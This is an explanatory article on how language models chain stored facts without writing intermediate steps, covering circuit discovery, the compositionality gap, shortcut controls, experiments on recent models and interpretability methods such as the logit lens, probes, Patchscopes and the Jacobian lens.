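# How language models chain stored facts: multi-hop reasoning circuits and the methods that find them

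## What is multi-hop inference, and what is a circuit?

Multi-hop inference means answering a question by joining two or more separate facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A person would reach the correct answer, Yoko Ono, by going from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Ono. The song is the source entity, Lennon the bridge entity and Ono the answer entity, and each step between them is a hop. Lennon's name appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if a model uses him to connect the two, it does so internally.

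Facts like these can be written as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity). Here the triples are (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), and they chain because the first ends with the entity that begins the second. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write such a chain as g(f(x)). If f takes a song to its performer and g takes a person to their spouse, then for x = Imagine, f(x) is John Lennon and g(f(x)) is Yoko Ono. English names the relations in the opposite order to the one in which they are applied, spouse before performer, so a model has already read both when it reaches the word "Imagine".

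The notation g(f(x)) describes the question but doesn't specify how a model computes the answer. Looking up each song in a table that lists its performer's spouse would give the same answers without computing f.

A model can also write out the middle step, for example "The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono." Such written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model answers at once and combines any facts internally. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the two explicit and implicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. Researchers testing for latent reasoning have to distinguish the two. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) exclude every case in which a model writes the bridge entity before its answer,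 and they still find that models chain some kinds of fact.

The Imagine question mentions neither Lennon nor Ono, so the model has to retrieve both facts from its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. Other prompts include the facts needed to answer them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use prompts such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to find it and copy it. Indirect object identification, a standard test case in circuit research, works the same way. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should pick Mary. A method's success on these tasks therefore doesn't show that it can trace how a model retrieves a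 stored fact.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own: each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

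$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. Applied from the bottom up, the formula makes the stream at any layer equal to the embedding plus everything that the components below have written. It is a running sum, and a contribution stays in it unless a later component subtracts it. The vector above "Imagine" can thus hold several things at once: that this is a song title, that the sentence asks for a performer, perhaps that the performer is Lennon.

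Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds in a mixture of what it reads there. The head calculates which positions to read from separately from what to take from them. An MLP layer processes each position without access to the others. It passes the vector through a large set of neurons and writes the result back. Barez and colleagues list retrieving facts among its usual functions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. In the Imagine prompt, the final position is the word "is", and a model that always picks the most probable token starts its answer correctly when the first token of "Yoko Ono" has the highest logit.

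A forward pass is one run from embeddings to logits. Each model has a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in LLaMA 3 8B and 80 in LLaMA 3 70B, two of the models that Biran and colleagues studied. Within a pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose the first ten layers establish, above "Imagine", that the performer is Lennon. A head in layer 11 or later can carry this to "is", and only components above that head can then use it to look up his spouse. The model could also do both lookups above "Imagine" and carry just the answer across, but the spouse lookup would still have to happen higher in the stack than the performer lookup. A longer prompt doesn't help because it adds positions but no layers.

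If the model writes down the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", that name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so the second hop can use every layer. Pan and colleagues treat depth as the main bottleneck for latent reasoning, and they cite a proof that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve inherently serial problems whose length grows with the input. The proof does not rule out two-hop questions, because their number of steps is fixed. Whether a real model can answer them without writing the step down depends on whether the layers above the first lookup can still supply the second fact.

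### Circuits, for one prompt and for a task

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate contributions from earlier components. This lets researchers draw the whole computation as a graph. Rai and colleagues define the model as a directed graph G = (N, E). Each node in N is a component, such as one attention head or the MLP of layer 5, and each edge in E is a direct causal path from one component to another. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers check a candidate circuit by switching off everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

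The full graphs are large. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A circuit for the Imagine prompt might include a head that brings "performer" to the position of "Imagine", some MLP layers that write Lennon there, a head that carries that information to the position of "is", and more MLP layers that raise the logit for Ono. Some researchers use nodes smaller than whole components, such as single neurons or features (directions in activation space that each stand for one concept).

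A behaviour may be a model's answer to one prompt or its performance on a whole task. Wu and Barez call a circuit for one prompt a query circuit and a circuit for a task a capability circuit, with the task represented by a dataset of examples. The usual way to find a capability circuit is to score every edge on each example, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of many one-prompt circuits.

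Averaging over examples relies on the model handling them all alike, and Rai and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. They mixed addition problems and box prompts in equal parts and ran a standard method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box prompts. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box prompts, which is worse than having no circuit. The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it contained parts of two mechanisms, but this could not be seen from its scores. The model can also handle variants of a single task differently. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

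A model may answer some two-hop questions about performers' spouses by first identifying the performer, and others from a memorised association. A circuit averaged over a few hundred such questions would blend the two mechanisms and might describe neither well.

Circuits for single prompts avoid the blending, but they are noisier. Wu and Barez tested a standard method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with a budget of 1,000 edges. Its one-prompt circuits recovered on average less than half of the model's performance, while the task circuit recovered roughly 65%. They attribute the gap to errors in the edge scores that averaging would have reduced, and they get better one-prompt circuits by sampling many candidates.

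Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use another method to trace single prompts, including the two-hop prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B completes with "Austin". In the trace, an attention head in layer 18 moves Austin from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Their walk-through doesn't mention the bridge entity, Texas. This doesn't show that the model skipped Texas, because the method traces what makes attention heads attend where they do, but not what makes an MLP layer produce its output.

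### Present or used

To look for information about John Lennon in the residual stream at "Imagine", researchers commonly use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that any later component uses it. The information might be there only because texts that mention the song tend to mention Lennon.

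*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates the gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses, in a setting where the correct mechanism is known. In transformers that process nested brackets, probes could recover nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the latest one still open). Removing the directions that carried depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link for the top-of-stack bracket made it collapse.

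The same gap appears when models make errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model chose the wrong value from several candidates. A probe on the final layer still recovered the right value in 74% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to remove or replace it and check whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits earlier work on "amnesic probing" with making explicit the distinction between information that a probe can find and information that the model uses. That work deleted what a probe had found, measured the model's behaviour, and found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the task.

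### Three routes to the answer

A model that completes the sentence with "Yoko Ono" may have taken any of at least three routes.

In the bridge route, the model resolves f(x) and then applies g to the result. This is what people usually mean by latent multi-hop reasoning. In its simplest version, Lennon becomes readable in lower layers than Ono does, though *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports many cases where this order does not hold.

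The direct route maps the source straight to the answer. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and a conversion to logits, can learn a bare association, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A model can learn such a link from text that mentions the source and answer together. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted how often the first and last entities of 3,000 chains occur together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, an open training corpus. Some pairs often did, while others, such as Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, hardly ever did. A model may use the direct route for the Imagine example, since plenty of writing about the song must mention Ono. In a more elaborate form of the direct route, the model treats "spouse of the performer of" as one relation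 and has memorised its values.

Guessing from frequency ignores the source. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question that ends in "the country of", where "United States" is likely to be right whatever came before. For the Imagine prompt, the guess would be whichever spouse of a performer appears most often in the training text.

The routes make different predictions about what a researcher should see:

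| Test | Bridge route | Direct route | Frequency guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for Lennon in the activations | Present, and later components read him | May be absent; if present, idle | May be absent; if present, idle |
| Replace the internal Lennon with another singer | Answer becomes that singer's spouse | No change | No change |
| Block attention to the position of "Imagine" | Answer lost | Answer lost | No change |
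| Edit the stored fact about Lennon's spouse | Answer follows, if the edit reaches the place that the second hop reads from | Old answer stays | Old answer stays |

Simpler checks need only the prompt. Biran and colleagues drop a question from their data if the model still says "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is", which points to a frequency guess, or after "The spouse of Imagine is", which points to a bare association. The second check misses a model that has memorised "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation, because that model would fail on the shortened prompt and so appear to reason through both steps. Yang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping only questions whose source and answer never occur together in any of 4.8 billion documents, a stand-in for training sets that most developers keep private.

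Failing to find the bridge entity is weaker evidence than finding it in use. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave Llama 3 3B film titles and had it supply the director's year of birth. They found no readable sign of the director in the model's processing when it answered correctly. They call such processing direct, but the results would look the same if the model represented the director in a form their methods could not decode. A model can also use both routes at once. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so a chain through Lennon and a direct association with the song can both raise the logit for Ono in one forward pass. If a researcher then removes Lennon and the answer stays the same, the chain may still have contributed, with the association strong enough to produce the answer alone.

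## Do language models chain facts without writing the steps down?

A model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono is his spouse, and still fail when one question requires both facts. Press and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened in GPT-3 models and named the result the compositionality gap. It is the share of chained questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose separate hops it answers correctly:

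$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions with both hops and the chain correct}}{\text{questions with both hops correct}}$$

If a model can recall both facts behind 200 chained questions but answers only 120 of them correctly, its gap is 40%. Questions where it can't recall one of the facts don't count, so the measure distinguishes failing to combine facts from lacking them.

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models. They showed each model ten solved examples, such as book titles paired with their authors' birth years, and then a new title, instead of asking a question in words. The gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, and from 74% to 49% between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models. The gains shrank as the models grew, and there were none between Llama 3 70B and 405B.

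These averages cover four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two of the tasks chain stored facts (from a book to its author's birth year, and from a park to its country's capital). The other two involve Spanish antonyms and simple arithmetic, so 39% isn't a rate for factual questions alone. The gap also varies widely by task, from 20% to 100% for Llama 3 3B across a longer list. How often the model answered both hops of a task correctly did not predict how often it could combine them.

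Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without that training. For DeepSeek, it was 31% with reasoning and 41% without. Reasoning models can write down the bridge entity, so their smaller gaps aren't evidence of latent reasoning. The gaps also don't show how much writing it down helps, because o4-mini and GPT-4o may differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

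The measure behind the 39% figure counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them, so it doesn't show that Llama 3 405B reasons latently the other 61% of the time. Khandelwal and Pavlick's study of the internals of smaller models suggests that they reach some correct answers without going through the bridge entity.

### Keeping shortcuts out of the score

Suppose a model can recall both facts behind each of 100 questions. It answers 20 correctly by chaining the facts and another 30 because the source and answer appeared together in its training text. Its measured gap is 50%, although it failed to chain the facts for 80% of the questions. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so some of the improvement with size could come from memorising more of these source-answer pairs.

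Biran and colleagues catch some shortcuts by dropping the source entity or the first relation from the prompt. Yang and colleagues go further, searching documents to discard questions whose source and answer entities may have appeared together in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that documents are hard to filter at the scale of a training corpus. A search for "Yoko Ono", for example, would miss a page that calls her only "Lennon's widow". They draw no firm conclusion about how much of the measured success is memory. Both kinds of filter can also remove too much, because a model that could have used a shortcut may have chained the facts anyway. The remaining questions involve entities that people seldom mention together, and a model may know those entities less well.

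Yang and colleagues found that success on the remaining questions depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of chained questions that a model answers correctly among those where it answers each hop correctly on its own. It is roughly one minus the gap. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year. For example, a question that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born has a year, 1984, as its bridge.

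A single overall score would therefore depend mostly on the mix of questions. A circuit study that tests only questions whose bridge is a country examines the models where they are strongest, and the models may have no similar circuit for questions whose bridge is a year.

### Invented facts

Researchers can avoid the filtering problem by making up the facts. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains in which a fictional person has a spouse and the spouse has a city of birth. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on these facts, using 30 wordings of each question and answer.

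For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243, the models saw only the individual facts, which tested whether they could join them by themselves.

The models could chain the facts when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, even though they recalled the single facts almost perfectly. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right city was about as unlikely as a random city from another question.

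One possible reason is that the model stores Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than Russ's marriage. Balesni and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, because facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50%. When they trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into the layers above, two-hop accuracy still didn't rise above chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers didn't help either.

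Accuracy rose when both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document. The model could have used either the direct route or the bridge route, since it can learn a link between Russ and Showing from a document that contains both. Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning also answered some of the questions when the prompt supplied the facts among ten unrelated chains, but then it didn't need to retrieve them from its weights.

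The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts, such as that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released, which the model could know only from its original training. Over 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing any steps.

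That score is low, but it is hard to explain unless the model chained the facts through Scala. Hassan-Virtanen appears only in the fine-tuning data, which mentions Scala but not its creator, Martin Odersky, so the model could not have learned a direct link from her to him. Guessing by frequency doesn't explain the score either, because the model did clearly better than a baseline of random responses.

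The score also understates how well the model chained the facts it had learned. It lacked about a third of the natural facts, so its success rate on questions where it had both facts was closer to 30%. That still leaves a compositionality gap of around 70%.

The same model can chain facts through Scala, so its failure with Russ and Hay must come from something about pairs of newly taught facts rather than a general inability to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one natural fact made such a difference and left the explanation to later work.

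### Longer chains of natural facts

A dataset from January 2026 tests models much larger than Llama 3 8B, using questions that combine real facts in ways that hardly any text would. Many of the questions have a number as an intermediate answer. One asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Other questions use the number to pick a US state by its order of joining the union, or add it to 1900 and ask who won a particular Nobel Prize or Oscar for that year. Asking for the state's flower or the winner's year of birth adds a third hop, and some questions have a fourth.

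Few writers have had a reason to connect Tesla's death with radon, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the link. Each template also has many possible answers, and a model that always gave the most common one would score under 5%.

The single facts are easy for a leading model. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the separate hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Answers without written reasoning were much worse:

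| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. For example, Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

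Filler tokens are extra text unrelated to the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. They give the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, and it may use the extra positions to run several lookups in parallel. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler.

However, some of the gain from filler may come from something other than extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication with 17 kinds of filler. The benefit varied greatly with the kind of filler and the prompt, and some fillers changed the answers partly by shifting the model into a different mode of behaviour.

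Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be inflated because users cannot switch off its reasoning. To get answers without reasoning, the tester supplied the opening of the model's reply, gave it 20 solved examples, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. But the service that relayed the responses might have left out some of the reasoning, so the model could have written out steps that the tester never saw. The tester put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

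The four-hop results are evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was not writing out hidden reasoning steps. Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of the four-hop questions when it could reason in writing, so Gemini 3 Pro should have scored well above chance if it had been doing the same.

These results, with or without filler, are higher than the 5% that Yang and colleagues found in 2024 for questions whose bridge was a year. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but numbers and years no longer seem to be a barrier for the best models.

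A related test from the same work shows that the hard part is looking up a fact that depends on an earlier result. When a question required Gemini 3 Pro to recall and add two numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, it was right 89% of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, accuracy dropped to 36%. Opus 4.5 dropped from 86% to 7%. A model can look up both numbers at the same time, in the same layers, but it needs the sum before it can look up the element, and by then fewer layers remain.

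Smaller models trained from scratch can barely chain facts without writing the steps down. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on a two-hop question about birth years. Most of the other models stayed near random guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of the larger models' advantage.

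### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, chains more facts than earlier models. Subramani wrote 24 new prompts for *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Subramani instructed both models to answer on the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

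Four of the prompts are versions of one question. The longest begins with the city of Einstein's birth and goes on to the longest river through that city, the river's last capital before the sea, the inventor who gave that capital's airport its name, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. Each of the other versions starts one link further along:

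| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra's largest drop, from 62% to 20%, comes from adding the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm. A model of this class has surely stored that fact, so the drop looks more like a limit on how many steps the model can carry out than a missing fact.

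Astra may still skip some steps. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could identify Belgrade without first working out the river. Subramani accepts that this might happen on some prompts but thinks it unlikely on most. The number of early links affects the model's accuracy more than it should if the model always skipped them.

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are rough figures from a small set of handwritten questions, without error bars.

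*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reports that Astra made no mistakes on another test, a benchmark with chains of up to ten lookups, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This doesn't show that Astra can recall ten connected facts from its weights, because following links in a lookup task is a different task. Astra already makes mistakes on much shorter chains in Subramani's questions.

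Astra's advantage extends beyond facts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. For each model, they estimated how long people need for the tasks it gets right half the time. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The estimate for Astra, on most of the same benchmarks, is between eight minutes and an hour, but it rests on a strong assumption. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of those tasks.

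The cause of the jump is disputed. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes the residual stream through the same layers more than once. Looping could matter a great deal for chaining because it would give the model another chance to retrieve a fact stored in low layers. Subramani favours this explanation.

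OpenAI has instead credited the model's greater intelligence. Its researcher Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

An arithmetic test suggests that depth, as OpenAI counts it, poorly predicts what the model can do. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* compares models on long series of small calculations, again with no reasoning tokens. Astra reached 50% success on series about seven times as long as GPT-4 could handle and four times as long as Sol could. Some of this success came from statistical shortcuts that predicted the result without computing every step. On new versions designed to prevent these shortcuts, Astra still outperformed the other models by a factor of about three.

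If Kahn's account is right, a forward pass in Astra does not go through the layers just once from bottom to top, and a component could send its output to one in a lower layer. A circuit found in an ordinary transformer such as Llama 3 might then describe only part of how Astra gets from Ulm to the right element.

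## How can an unwritten intermediate fact be read from a model's activations?

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model went through John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono, so researchers examine the residual stream partway through the forward pass, for instance at the word "Imagine" in a middle layer. They then turn the vector there into a word, mostly using one of four methods: the logit lens, trained probes, Patchscopes or the Jacobian lens.

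### The logit lens

At the end of a forward pass, a model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations at a middle layer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* writes it as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The result is a ranking of the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. A high rank for "Lennon" at the position of the word "Imagine" is a sign that the activation encodes the bridge entity. The method needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers represent Lennon in the same direction that the last layer uses to output his name. This is roughly true in later layers and much less so in earlier ones. The logit lens also ranks tokens as predictions of the next word, and the word that follows "Imagine" in the prompt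 is "is", not "Lennon".

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues relied on this lens in an early study of latent two-hop reasoning, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024). The group, which later built the shortcut-free test, wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

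The recall score for the first hop is the log-probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name, at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". The test compared the score for Stevie Wonder on this prompt with his score when the song was changed to "Thriller". By chance, the original song would give the higher score half the time. In the best layer, it did so in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest.

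A model might pass this test just by associating the title with the singer, so the researchers also kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". An association with the title should raise the score in both prompts. The rates were somewhat lower, at 63% and 76%.

For the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that raised the recall score fastest. If the model uses Wonder to find the mother, its predictions should move closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again against a chance rate of 50%. The smallest model passed both tests together in up to 46% of cases, against 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type. On 12 of the 52 types, the 70-billion-parameter model passed both tests more than 64% of the time.

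The evidence was weaker for the second hop partly because the test was harder. The first test only compares how readable a name is in two prompts, while the second requires a small change at one layer and one position to affect the answer. Yang and colleagues note that the real chain may be spread over several layers and tokens, so their figures could be a lower bound. But they counted only the direction of each change, not its size, so a pass doesn't mean the answer depended much on the bridge.

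### Trained probes

Probing doesn't require the middle layers to use the same directions as the output. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard method. The researchers save the residual stream at chosen positions, label each vector with the value the probe should predict, and train a separate logistic regression for each layer on 80% of the examples. Accuracy on the other 20% shows how well a weighted sum of the vector's entries predicts the label at each layer. To look for Lennon, a researcher would train the probes on vectors from many song titles, labeled with their performers.

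A probe can detect only what its labels cover, and a linear probe misses information that a weighted sum cannot recover. A probe can also score well by memorising words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. If its training data pairs "Imagine" with the label "Lennon", the probe can learn that fact itself and then output Lennon even if the model never stored the connection. Testing on songs that were not in the training set guards against this, as does a control task in which each word gets a random label. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score is weak evidence about the model.

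Even a probe that finds real information may rely on parts of the vector that the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* analyzed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

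### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model itself describe the vector. The researcher runs the Imagine prompt and saves the vector above "Imagine" at some layer. A second prompt might contain a few names with short descriptions, followed by a placeholder word. As the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved one, then lets the model continue the text. If it writes "John Lennon, English musician", the saved vector contained information that led the model to name him.

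Patchscopes needs no labels, and the model can write out a whole name or phrase. But the method assumes that the saved vector keeps its meaning when inserted into a second run, and that run gives the model extra computation. Suppose the vector contains only the song's identity. If the researcher inserts it at a low layer, the layers above can look up the performer, and the description will name Lennon although the first run had not yet identified him. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also warn that methods that produce free text can add details that the activation doesn't contain. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity in two-hop questions.

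### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It replaces the logit lens's assumption about directions with a measurement. A tiny change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these shifts. For each layer, the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

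$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right) \quad \text{over all passages and all positions } s \ge t$$

Here L is the last layer and s is the position where the effect appears.

The researchers then use the average to translate an activation into final-layer terms before applying the normal output steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

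If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens with its scores turned into probabilities. In practice, the researchers usually measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

Counting later positions matters because a model often retrieves a fact before outputting it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. The review attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to counting later positions. Versions that counted only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens.

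The Jacobian on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing with that word at that moment. Averaging the Jacobian over many passages mostly keeps the general tendency.

An older method, the tuned lens, also translates each layer, but it learns to do so by predicting the model's final output, so it often jumps ahead to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on a prompt that leads through Mars to the answer "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars", but below layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "valea".

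The J-lens assumes that one linear map per layer is a good enough summary for every context. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens fails to read it. In the last layers, as Barez and colleagues note, the readings collapse towards the model's output. The lens also lists words without the relations between them. It could show "Lennon" and "spouse" together, but not whose spouse the activations represent.

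### Swapping and suppressing the bridge

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In middle layers the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the spider for an ant. Each token has a J-lens vector, its row of $W_U J_\ell$. With the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V, the swap is

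$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here c holds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (the matrix that extracts those amounts), and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the bridge with a random alternative from the same category changed the answer to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the model were guessing from frequency or using a memorised link from source to answer, its answer should not change in this way.

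Another possible explanation is that the vector for "spider" contains a little of the answer "8", so swapping in "ant" also brings in some "6". If so, swapping the bridge and swapping the answer directly should work at the same depth. The researchers found that the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. An outside reviewer found this convincing overall. But when the reviewer repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the bridge vector may still carry part of the answer for individual questions.

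The researchers also represented each bridge entity without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into the part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-lens part fixed. Most of what this kind of probe picks up about the bridge entity therefore has little direct effect on the answer.

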